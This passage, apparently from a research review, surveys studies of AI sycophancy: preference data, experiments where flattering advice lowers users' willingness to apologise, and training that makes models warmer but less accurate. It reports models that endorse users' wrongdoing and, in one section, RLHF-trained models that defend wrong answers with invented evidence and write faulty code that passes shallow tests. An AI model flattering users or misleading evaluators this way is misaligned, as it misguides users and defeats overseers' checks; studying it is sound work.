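For validation, indirectness and framing, GPT-4o labels each reply 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. These labels matched the majority vote of three trained annotators at least 83% of the time. A model's score is its average label minus the average for human replies to the same questions, so a model that scores zero shows the behaviour as often as people do. For moral sycophancy, the model being tested reads a conflict from one person's point of view and then from the other's, and it counts as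 sycophantic if it tells both people that they are not at fault.

In response to 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, eleven models validated the user 72% of the time, compared with 22% for people, and accepted the user's framing 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people. In two-sided conflicts, the models absolved both parties 48% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues then applied the first three measures to existing preference data. They compared preferred and rejected replies to 1,445 advice queries from PRISM, UltraFeedback and LMSys, and in 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. These are the shares of replies showing each behaviour:

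| Behaviour | Advice, preferred | Advice, rejected | HH-RLHF, preferred | HH-RLHF, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Indirectness | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences in validation and indirectness were statistically significant in both collections, but those in framing were not. If the labels of the two replies in each advice pair were independent, about 46% of the pairs would contain one validating and one non-validating reply, and the 5-percentage-point gap would mean that the validating reply was preferred in 55% of those. Replies to the same question probably resemble each other, which would make such pairs rarer and the validating reply's share of wins higher.

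*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the first preprint of the same project, tested eight models on five behaviours. One was indirect action, advice that helps the user cope without changing the situation, such as suggesting deep breaths to someone who should leave a bad relationship. The preprint covered 1,404 advice queries and did not include HH-RLHF. Preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they did not differ detectably in indirect action or in accepting the user's framing. The conference version dropped indirect action and replaced a one-sided test of moral endorsement with the two-sided one.

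The preprint classifies validation and indirect language as linguistic expression, and indirect action and framing as content. By this classification, preferred and rejected replies differed in tone but not detectably in substance. With well over a thousand pairs, a preference for replies that accept the user's framing would probably have shown up if it were as large as the preference for validation. The records therefore support the claim that raters slightly favour a comforting tone, but give much less support to the claim that they favour worse advice. Cheng and colleagues did not test the most important case, which is whether people preferred replies that cleared the user of blame.

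This evidence overlaps with the findings on length. In the preprint, 946 of the 1,404 queries came from PRISM, where longer answers did better, and expressing sympathy makes an answer longer. A simple comparison of preferred and rejected replies cannot show whether people liked the sympathy itself or liked fuller answers that also contained it. Another 99 queries came from UltraFeedback, which consists of AI feedback, so a small part of the result does not reflect human preferences.

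### Can a measure of sycophancy penalize kindness?

ELEPHANT would label a reply that comforts someone after a bereavement as validating, even though comfort is appropriate there. Cheng and colleagues say that the right amount of affirmation depends on context. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) go further in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, arguing that the behaviours ELEPHANT counts against a model are also ways of disagreeing well. Psychologists use the term conversational receptiveness for language that shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view. Its signs include acknowledging the other person's perspective, hedging, and pointing out areas of agreement, all of which are possible without giving in.

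Isley and colleagues tested this on posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole" where the top-ranked comment blamed the poster. They gave each reply one point for each of ELEPHANT's three labels that applied, and another if it was more positive than the reply it was compared with. Among replies that found the poster in the wrong, this score had a correlation of 0.64 with receptiveness.

They then had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite the human comments to be more receptive while keeping the verdict. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten comments received much higher sycophancy scores. In the running example, a reply that calls reading the messages a breach of trust would look more sycophantic if it first acknowledged the user's fear, even if its advice to apologise stayed the same.

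A preregistered experiment tested whether readers value receptiveness. Each of 200 participants read five posts and compared an original reply with a more receptive version of similar length that still put the poster in the wrong. Participants rated the quality of the rewritten human comments 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also thought the poster would be more likely to listen to those comments, and they would rather have taken a problem of their own to the rewritten commenter. The gain in rated quality was slightly larger, at 1.66 points, among participants who thought the poster was wrong, so sympathy for the poster's case cannot explain the preference.

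Making AI replies more receptive had a much weaker effect, raising their ratings by only 0.13 points, probably because they were already much more receptive than the Reddit comments. This matters for preference training, which usually compares one model's reply with another's. Readers clearly prefer tact to Reddit's bluntness, but the experiment gives little reason to think that extra tact would win many votes when both assistants are already polite. The participants were also judging advice to strangers. Isley and colleagues measured how the participants expected posters to react, but did not check whether any posters listened to the advice.

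Telling a model to be more receptive can also bias its judgement towards the user. Isley and colleagues compared a model's judgement of a user's own account with its judgement of a neutral, third-person version. A score of 0.50 means that the user's perspective made no difference overall, and higher scores mean that the model blamed the user less when the user gave the account. An instruction to be more receptive raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models judged first and then used a separate tool to revise the wording, receptiveness rose but their scores stayed at about 0.50 or below, which shows that tone can change without changing the judgement.

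*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of ELEPHANT and proposes scoring sycophancy and validation separately. Its sycophancy scale covers whether a model's judgements follow the evidence, and its validation scale covers whether the model accurately acknowledges what the user has shared. In one example, a team leader is angry that a colleague missed a deadline and suspects sabotage. A good reply recognises the anger and points out that a missed deadline does not prove intent. A reply can fail by accepting the accusation, ignoring the anger, or both.

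In one test, eight models responded to 500 scenarios in which a simulated user argued, insisted or appealed for sympathy over five messages. With ordinary instructions, the models failed on sycophancy in 26% to 64% of the relevant scenarios, while seven of the eight failed on validation in no more than 5.5%. An instruction to put accuracy first sharply reduced sycophancy in every model, but validation failures rose in all eight, significantly in five. Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4% on sycophancy but rose from 5.5% to 41.8% on validation. Both changes would count as progress on a benchmark that scored less validation as an improvement.

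A third prompt, with instructions to be both firm and proportionately warm, reduced sycophancy in the four models tested without making validation worse. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote that prompt with their own scoring rules in mind, so the result shows that the combination is possible but is weak evidence of how easily it would carry over to other tests. FIGS also scores conversations with finished models, not preference pairs, so it doesn't show how much of the extra validation in preferred replies was warranted.

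ELEPHANT partly answers these criticisms. It scores advice relative to human replies, so a model can offer some comfort without penalty. Its moral measure does not depend on warmth, because politeness does not justify telling each party to the same quarrel that they are blameless. Individual cases are still open to doubt, because GPT-4o wrote the second party's version of each story and may sometimes have made that narrator really seem blameless. These points defend ELEPHANT's test of models better than its analysis of preference data, which relied on the labels that critics say confuse kindness with deference.

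### When the user's moral claim is wrong

Agreeing with an invalid moral claim is harder to defend as tact. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for a preference for agreeable replies in three sets of human choices. The choices favoured the more agreeable reply by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Many comparisons were ties, which gave no evidence in either direction.

The datasets diverged most on invalid moral claims. In Chatbot Arena, the gap in favour of agreeable replies was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, another collection of human preferences, it was −2.3 points, slightly favouring the less agreeable replies. By contrast, Findeis and colleagues found a strength of only 0.04 for agreement in a general sample of Arena votes. The two studies used different measures and selections of data, but a large gap on a narrow class of questions could disappear in a general average.

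The opposite signs are also a reason not to treat a taste for moral reassurance as a fixed fact about people, whatever explains the difference between the datasets. Both datasets record real human choices, yet they would push a model in different directions on the questions where agreement does the most harm, so anyone who chooses between them is also making a decision about the advice the model will give.

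### What a correlation can mean

Preference records show which features winning replies tend to have, but not why raters chose those replies. Suppose raters care only about whether a reply considers the partner whose messages the user read, and choose at random when both replies do or neither does. If 60% of validating replies consider the partner, compared with 40% of blunt ones, validating replies will win 60% of their comparisons with blunt ones, even though the raters ignore validation.

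An analyst could remove this false credit by also recording whether each reply considered the partner, but this works only for features that someone thought to measure and measured well. Chen and colleagues, for instance, counted validation by searching for particular phrases. A sympathetic paragraph without those phrases would make an answer longer without raising its validation count, so part of the apparent reward for length in PRISM could be a reward for sympathy. Similarly, studies of sympathy that do not account for length could credit sympathy with some of the reward for length.

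Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same message. Easy questions and generous raters therefore cannot produce the association, because they affect every answer in the conversation. In their finding about earlier requests for brevity, the request came before the rating, but the finding does not establish that a developer could change someone's taste, or predict it reliably, by asking about length.

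A vote between two soothing replies also cannot show how people would have rated a frank and affectionate one, though the popularity of the rewritten Reddit comments suggests that it could do well.

However, even an accidental correlation affects what a reward model learns. If validating replies win 60% of the time because they tend to consider the partner, the model may learn to reward validation instead, especially if soothing phrases are easier to detect than real attention to another person's interests. This does little damage while the two occur together, but training can then teach the assistant to supply only the phrases. Its score will rise even though its replies have lost the quality raters wanted. To find out which feature people actually reward, researchers have to vary one and hold the other fixed.

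## Rating experiments: how people judge advice when its tone or stance is varied

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how confident replies sounded by giving language models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious and unsure. The models summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers scored the replies for overall quality. Another group checked them for errors and could use Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked about 60 replies for each instruction themselves to estimate how many errors the crowdworkers had missed.

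| Hidden instruction | Replies with factual errors, by crowdworkers' count | By researchers' count |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

By the researchers' count, the authoritative replies contained the most factual errors, yet crowdworkers found the fewest in them. Quality scores also rose with perceived assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), although this may be partly because good replies sound more assertive. The researchers' samples were small, and they knew what they were looking for. The cautious replies were also shorter, so they had fewer claims to get wrong, but length cannot easily explain why crowdworkers missed so many more errors in the confident replies. The models are long obsolete, but the finding is about human readers and probably still holds.

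People judged quality somewhat better when they had a checklist. Crowdworkers who had just looked for specific errors gave quality scores that reflected those errors more closely than scores from people who used their own criteria.

### Siding with the user in a conflict

When the advice is about quarrels, researchers vary the adviser's verdict instead. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reports the main experiments of this kind. Cheng also led the ELEPHANT project.

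The researchers first measured how often 11 models, all available in 2025, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They report that the models did so 49% more often than people. This appears to be a difference in percentage points, because the human rate in one of the comparisons is zero, and no relative increase can be calculated from zero. On open-ended requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of replies that took a clear side, and the models' average was 48 points higher. Most of the models' replies took no clear side and were excluded, which left 885 of 3,027 questions for the median model.

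Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States then tested how endorsement affects people. In two of them, participants read one of four dilemmas adapted from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole" and imagined being the person who posted it. They then read a reply that endorsed or disapproved of the poster's behaviour. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which has the same title, GPT-4o wrote the endorsing replies unprompted. It then wrote disapproving versions in its usual style, using the arguments of a Reddit commenter who had blamed the poster. After reading the reply, participants wrote a message to the other person in the dilemma, then answered questions about themselves and the adviser.

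In the third experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their own lives, such as excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business, and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. Hidden instructions told the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The endorsing version sided with users about as often as leading commercial models did.

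The table shows how much higher or lower participants' answers were after endorsement than after disapproval. Participants rated trust from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7. Willingness to repair combines three statements, about apologising, making things better and changing one's own behaviour.

| Outcome | Dilemmas, style also varied | Dilemmas, supposed author also varied | Own conflict, live chat |
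|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Every difference was statistically significant. The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm views and knew more than the model did. Even then, people who had talked to the endorsing model felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

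In one experiment, participants read identical replies to dilemmas but were told that either a person or an AI had written them. They trusted the writer more and rated the reply higher when told it came from a person. However, the label had no detectable effect on how much the reply changed their view of the conflict, so telling users that advice comes from an AI may do little to protect them from being swayed by it.

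### Endorsement without friendliness

The other experiment with dilemmas varied the verdict and its style independently. GPT-4o rewrote the endorsing and disapproving replies in the casual, intimate tone of a close friend while keeping their content. Each participant saw a friendly or machine-like reply that either took their side or did not.

Friendliness had no detectable effect on how right participants felt they were, how willing they were to make amends, how highly they rated the reply or whether they would return. The one clear exception was moral trust, where a friendly style reduced the advantage of endorsing replies by 0.57 points, removing most of it.

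This result fits poorly with the idea that raters reward tone over substance. Here they rewarded substance, in the form of a favourable verdict, and a friendlier delivery did not raise their ratings further. The result also differs from the preference records, in which the winning replies were slightly more comforting but no more likely to accept the user's framing. The experiment compared directly opposite verdicts, whereas two replies from one assistant often give much the same advice and differ mainly in tone.

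The experiment covered only one part of tone and did not separately vary length, confidence, formatting or sympathy for the user's feelings. A reply that clears someone of blame is also likely to reassure them, so raters may have rewarded endorsement partly because it was comforting. The estimates for quality were precise only to about a third of a point, so the experiment could have missed a small preference for friendliness.

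### Was the endorsement wrong?

Endorsement is a mistake only if the user did something wrong. For the dilemmas, the evidence of wrongdoing was a Reddit verdict, with the top comment taken as the community's view, according to the preprint. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's users have their own norms. They also chose dilemmas on which Reddit and GPT-4o disagreed, and these may have been less clear-cut than the average post.

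The choice of posts also affected the survey of models, in which models cleared the poster 51% of the time on 2,000 Reddit posts and people did so 0% of the time. The human figure is zero because Cheng and colleagues used only posts where the verdict went against the poster. Individual readers would probably have cleared some of those posters.

In the third experiment's live conversations, participants brought deliberately ambiguous conflicts, and nobody else judged who was at fault. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, in which case it was the disapproving model that misled them. The experiment therefore shows that a model's stance can change people's judgement of their own conduct, but not how often the endorsing model changed it in the wrong direction.

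In a July 2026 letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts that the experiments establish a causal effect but questions the human standard used for comparison. In passages that Simanaitis (2026) quotes in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Meng points out that people are also likely to be sycophantic in ordinary social life, and that highly rated comments from strangers may not capture this. Meng also warns that less sycophantic models might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

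Cheng and colleagues reply in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right human baseline depends on the role people expect an AI to play, and that no single baseline fits because one assistant may serve as adviser, editor and neutral outsider. They chose people with no stake in the conflict as their baseline because users often see AI as neutral, and they found similar results with judgements from online crowdworkers. They leave open whether the judgements of friends and relatives would be closer to those of the models.

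The endorsing model's reply is convincing because it seems to come from an outsider. A friend might be just as indulgent, but the user would know that a friend was speaking. Participants in the experiments often called the endorsing model "objective", "fair" or "honest".

A bigger problem with the design is that it has no neutral adviser. If people are more willing to apologise after disapproval than after endorsement, disapproval may have raised their willingness, endorsement may have lowered it, or both. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic assistant with an impartial one in a separate experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic assistant had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

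That result suggests that the disapproving model accounts for some of the difference in the *Science* experiments. But people can blame the other person less without being ready to apologise, and an impartial reply is a doubtful baseline because Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took neutral replies as implicit approval. A user who confesses to reading a partner's messages and gets only a list of perspectives may reasonably take the reply to mean that they did nothing very wrong.

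### From a higher rating to a training signal

Cheng and colleagues argue that training on users' immediate satisfaction has probably already pushed models towards appeasement. Their experiments support part of this argument, but each participant rated only one adviser, whereas much preference data comes from people choosing between two replies.

In the live experiment, the confidence interval for quality implies that ratings within each group had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, someone who had talked to the endorsing model would give a higher rating than someone who had talked to the disapproving one about 59% of the time, compared with the 55% vote in the theoretical example. But this rough calculation compares ratings from different people. Someone who saw both replies together might notice what the endorsing one had left out, or might like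 it even more next to an unwelcome criticism.

Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people each hold short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, in random order and without labels. The three assistants had the same instructions on tone and formatting and differed only in how they responded to the user's views. When asked which assistant they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% of participants picked the sycophantic one. The reported test statistic implies that the other two received about 25% and 20%. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds for these choices, participants choosing between just two assistants would pick the sycophantic one over the more popular alternative roughly 69% of the time, and over the less popular one roughly 73% of the time.

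People who chose the sycophantic assistant tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice. In another of the experiments, 391 participants rated a sycophantic assistant well above a neutral one for emotional support and recognition of their strengths, but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives. So they valued the support and recognition, and did not simply mistake agreement for better information. An overall preference vote would not record what they valued.

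These choices are more like a user's decision about which assistant to use than a paid annotator's work. The single ratings in the *Science* experiments are most like thumbs-up ratings. Paid annotators usually judge other people's quarrels, as readers did in the experiment by Isley and colleagues. Those readers gave high ratings to tactful replies that still found the poster at fault. The *Science* experiments did not compare such replies with endorsing ones. In the live conversations, the alternative to endorsement was a model instructed to find the user's conduct morally unacceptable, which is harsher than advice needs to be to hold the user accountable.

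Intentions are also weaker evidence than behaviour. Cheng and colleagues asked participants whether they would return to the adviser and whether they would apologise, but did not observe whether they did either. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks, some of whom talked to an assigned assistant every other day. People assigned the sycophantic assistant consistently found it more helpful than others found the neutral one, and felt increasingly understood by it. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), which a rating taken after each chat would have missed.

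### What happens to decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, observed choices directly, most of them for real money. Their 1,510 participants each completed ten of thirty tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, investing it or estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided at once, without AI advice, or first talked for a few minutes with a chatbot. The chatbot was either an ordinary one or one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

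The ordinary chatbot was biased towards the user. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it agreed more than it disagreed in every task. Yet it brought participants who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without advice, the two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22. The gap should have widened if people took the advice at face value, and 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that it would.

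The more sycophantic chatbot, for which 77% of considerations were supporting, left the gap almost unchanged compared with no advice. Sycophancy therefore affected decisions by cancelling most of the benefit of having an adviser. That benefit seems to come from information, since the ordinary chatbot made answers more accurate in tasks with a correct solution, and choices converged more after conversations in which it raised more opposing arguments or objective facts.

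Conlon and Schwardmann explain the result with a model of two users who start with different guesses about the best choice. The AI has some information of its own, which points to a value s. It shifts its message by an amount b towards each user's leaning, so one user receives s + b and the other s − b. Each user expects a shift of b̂ and subtracts it, then averages the corrected message with their original guess, giving the message a weight of w. If the original guesses were a distance D apart, then

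change in the gap between their choices = w · (2(b − b̂) − D)

When users expect exactly the right amount of slant (b = b̂), the gap shrinks by wD, however sycophantic the AI is. When they underestimate the slant, the gap shrinks less, and it grows only if the unexpected part, b − b̂, is more than half of D. Uncertainty about the slant lowers w and leads users to make less use of the advice.

As an illustration, the experimental results give a w of about 0.21 in this formula if users judged the ordinary chatbot's slant correctly. The more sycophantic chatbot's slant would then have exceeded what they expected by about 0.44 standard deviations, a little less than the 0.51 needed to make the two groups diverge. People who used AI at least weekly also converged more than others, which fits the model if experience had taught them to discount AI's agreement. But frequent users may differ in other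 ways, and the experiment did not directly measure how much slant anyone expected.

After each conversation, participants said whether they wanted the same chatbot in a later task, knowing that their answer might affect whether they got it. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the more sycophantic one again, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and they rated it slightly less useful and enjoyable. Both chatbots took the user's side, so this result is compatible with the preference for a sycophantic assistant over a neutral or challenging one. People may like some agreement without wanting more.

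The results are reassuring about financial choices and puzzles, but they transfer less easily to personal conflicts. Choices also converged on tasks about fairness or generosity, but none involved people judging how they had treated someone they knew. The advice was also more balanced than in the *Science* experiment. Over a third of the ordinary chatbot's considerations went against the user's leaning, whereas the endorsing model in *Science* encouraged users to consider the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its messages. Even a user who discounts the praise cannot learn the other person's side from advice that omits it.

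People may also be worse at spotting the slant when the subject is their own behaviour. Cheng and colleagues report that participants were about as likely to call the endorsing model objective as the disapproving one. In the experiment that varied the supposed author, endorsement had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, or in Conlon and Schwardmann's terms, users with a low b̂. Cheng and colleagues measured that belief rather than assigning it at random, so something else may have made those people easier to influence.

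### When people distrust agreement

In some experiments, people trusted an agreeable model less. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, asked 100 people factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. Half used ordinary ChatGPT, and half used a version instructed to agree with whatever they had guessed. They had to consult the chatbot on the first question but could ignore it on the next two. Of the 50 people using ordinary ChatGPT, 47 consulted it and followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 of the 50 using the agreeable version.

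Some of this was a sensible reaction to wrong answers. Carro told half of each group the correct answer after each question, and self-reported trust in the agreeable version fell significantly only among those people. Even so, of the 16 people who relied on the agreeable version throughout without learning the answers, 15 said its responses were not reliable or accurate, and 12 blamed its tendency to agree with them. Carro notes that the agreement was highly exaggerated. The study also excluded participants whose chatbot had slipped into giving accurate answers, which made the agreeable version more uniformly sycophantic than a real product would be.

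*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) varied agreement and compliments separately in an experiment with 224 people. The chatbot either complimented the user or kept a neutral manner, and either adapted its opinions to the user's or kept its own. Among people who received compliments, those whose chatbot also adapted its opinions found it less authentic and trusted it less. But when the chatbot's manner was neutral, agreement increased trust. The *Science* experiment fits the same pattern, since moral trust fell when an endorsing reply was also friendly.

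These results probably differ from the preference for endorsement because of what people could notice and what they wanted. A chatbot that repeats a user's guess about when Napoleon died is obviously useless, because the user wanted the correct date. But someone who describes a quarrel may hope to hear that they were right, and has no correct answer to check the response against. The endorsement in the *Science* study was also hard to recognise as flattery, because the models rarely told users outright that they were "right" and tended to use neutral, academic-sounding language (Stanford University, 2026). Ratings from people like these would teach a model to avoid obvious flattery, but would still reward it for siding with the user in a way that sounded impartial.

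## Training experiments: what models learn from different rewards

Ratings show which replies people like, but not how a model will behave after training on those ratings. To find out, researchers change the training signal, keep the rest of the procedure as constant as they can, and compare the resulting models. Few of these experiments collect human ratings during training, because someone would have to rate every new reply the model produces. They usually use a reward model, a formula, an LLM judge or a simulated user instead.

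### Longer answers and more convincing ones

Two early experiments used small models that are now obsolete. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, applied RLHF to Llama-7B with three sets of preferences: human comparisons of answers to general questions, preferences derived from upvotes on technical questions, and synthetic preferences about conversations. Replies grew longer in all three cases, and on the general questions the average length rose from 100 tokens to 230.

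To see how much of the higher reward came from length, they sorted replies into 20-token bands and compared scores before and after training within each band. Only 2% of the gain remained for general questions, 27% for conversations and 53% for technical questions. They then replaced the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − | length / target length − 1 |

A reply of the target length, which was 156 tokens for the general questions, gets the full reward whatever it contains. The table shows how often LLM judges preferred each method's replies to those of the original fine-tuned model, so 50% means no improvement.

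| Task | Ordinary RLHF | Reward for length alone | Longest of eight drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Technical questions | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Conversations | 63% | 64% | 52% |

Any preference the judges had for length cannot fully explain the result. On general questions, the length-trained model's replies did better than the longest drafts, even though they were shorter on average (118 tokens against 141). Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target. When they removed the penalty, the win rate for conversations fell from 64% to 51%.

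Training for length therefore added some useful content. More troublingly, reward models fitted to preferences did no better than a word count. On the general questions, the reward model predicted the preferred answer 61.5% of the time. After the researchers balanced the data so that longer answers had no advantage, its accuracy fell to 52.6%, little better than guessing. People still favour longer replies in later preference records, including PRISM and votes from Chatbot Arena, so a reward model trained on them without a correction could also learn to reward length.

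In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training made answers more correct or only more convincing. Llama-2-7B read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. They trained one version against a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes, and another against a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments. In a separate task, they rewarded a 7-billion-parameter coding model when its program passed the two simplest available tests, which imitated the light checks that human evaluators tended to make.

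Human evaluators then judged the results without knowing which model had produced them. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. A false positive is a wrong answer that an evaluator accepts as correct.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Rise in false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 23.5 points |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 24.1 points |
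| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the trained model's mistakes were not simply on harder questions. On the reading task, the trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On the programming task, they wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the tests that evaluators thought to try.

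Three minutes is very little time to read about 5,000 tokens, and a patient reader would have caught more errors. But people who rate replies in bulk also hurry. Hosking and colleagues had found that readers miss errors in confident replies, and Wen and colleagues showed that a model trained with ordinary RLHF can learn to exploit this kind of weakness without being instructed to mislead. The method Wen and colleagues used needs a known right answer, which most personal advice lacks.

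### Fine-tuning on warm replies

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained language models to be warmer, which neither of the previous experiments did. Their experiment, published in *Nature* as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, used supervised fine-tuning. It does not test RLHF or preference data, because the training used no reward model or human ratings.

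The training examples came from 1,617 conversations donated by ChatGPT users, balanced between factual, creative, technical and advice requests, refusals and other messages. GPT-4o rewrote the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with expressions of empathy, inclusive pronouns, informal wording and validating language. The researchers told it to preserve the exact meaning and factual accuracy, and compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals. They then fine-tuned Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the warm replies. The new models scored higher on an automatic measure of warmth, and human raters also found them warmer.

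The researchers tested each model before and after this training on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models gave wrong answers 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, with increases ranging from 4.9 points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medical questions. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which may describe particular models and conditions rather than averages.

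Ibrahim and colleagues also made the questions more like real conversations by adding a sentence about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the model, or the stakes. Sometimes they added a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. The table shows the gap in errors between the warm and original models, estimated with several regressions.

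| What accompanied the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Any of three emotions | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Among the emotions, sadness widened the gap most, while anger and happiness did not change it significantly. This is worrying because people often ask for advice when they are unhappy. The 11-point figure for wrong beliefs includes mistakes that the warm models would have made anyway. In the same analysis, they made 6.8 points more errors even when the user expressed no belief or emotion, so only about four of the 11 points reflect a greater tendency to agree with the user.

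Four further checks tested other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length reduced the gap only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Instructing three of the models to be warm, instead of training them to be, also tended to reduce accuracy, though less consistently.

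In the most important check, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on direct, concise and emotionally neutral ("cold") rewrites of the same conversations. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 points below. The cold models were significantly more accurate than the warm ones in 79% of comparisons. They conclude that warmth, rather than fine-tuning itself, probably caused the warm models' loss of accuracy.

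*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes that warmth caused the losses. It reports that fine-tuning on the same conversations without warm rewriting lowered accuracy as much or more. The comparison with cold training could not have revealed this, because those replies had been rewritten too. Perhaps imitating old ChatGPT replies lowers accuracy, and a cold style offsets the damage by encouraging direct answers. Warm and cold training would then still produce different results, but the difference would not show that warmth did the harm. However, a general loss of accuracy doesn't readily explain why the gap widened when users expressed sadness.

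The "warm" style that the models learned in this experiment included validating language, and validation can become agreement. Fifty checked rewrites are also too few to rule out occasional softened corrections among the other 3,600. The result is therefore stronger evidence about a style that combines friendliness with affirmation than about friendliness alone, which barely affected people's judgements in the *Science* experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

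*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that generic warmth training weakened models' safety behaviour, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues saw no such change in refusals. It also found modest declines in general knowledge in every model tested. These differences suggest that the side effects depend on the training examples and the starting model, as well as on how warm the result sounds.

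The *Nature* experiment used factual questions because they have clear answers, but Ibrahim and colleagues also report early evidence that the warm models affirmed users too readily in personal advice. They suggest that the link between warmth and error may come from human writing in which people sacrifice honesty for kindness, or from earlier preference training in which raters rewarded warmth over correctness. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that preference training added little to the sycophancy already present after supervised fine-tuning.

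### Changing an AI judge's instructions

Bhattacharjee and colleagues did change the reward, which came from an LLM judge. They suspected that developers who told a judge to reward a pleasant quality, such as supportiveness, might accidentally reward unwarranted agreement.

The researchers began with 3,602 labels for values and groups of values from a catalogue of AI conversations. A language model estimated how likely each was to encourage sycophancy. For each of the 200 rated most likely, the model then predicted, in 20 test scenarios, whether a judge who strongly prioritised that value would prefer a sycophantic reply to an appropriate one. From the values most strongly linked to sycophancy in these predictions, the researchers picked 20 that differed in meaning, including empathy, courtesy and mentorship.

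Another model wrote a scoring rubric for each value from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy. Some rubrics rewarded sycophancy anyway. The rubric for social harmony favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The one for narrative integrity penalised replies that "question the user's account", which would lower the score of an adviser who asked what the user had left out about the partner. Each value also had an opposite rubric, which typically favoured accuracy, criticism or directness.

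The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, separately on each rubric. For every prompt the model wrote eight replies, the judge scored them from 1 to 5, and the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compared each score with the others:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

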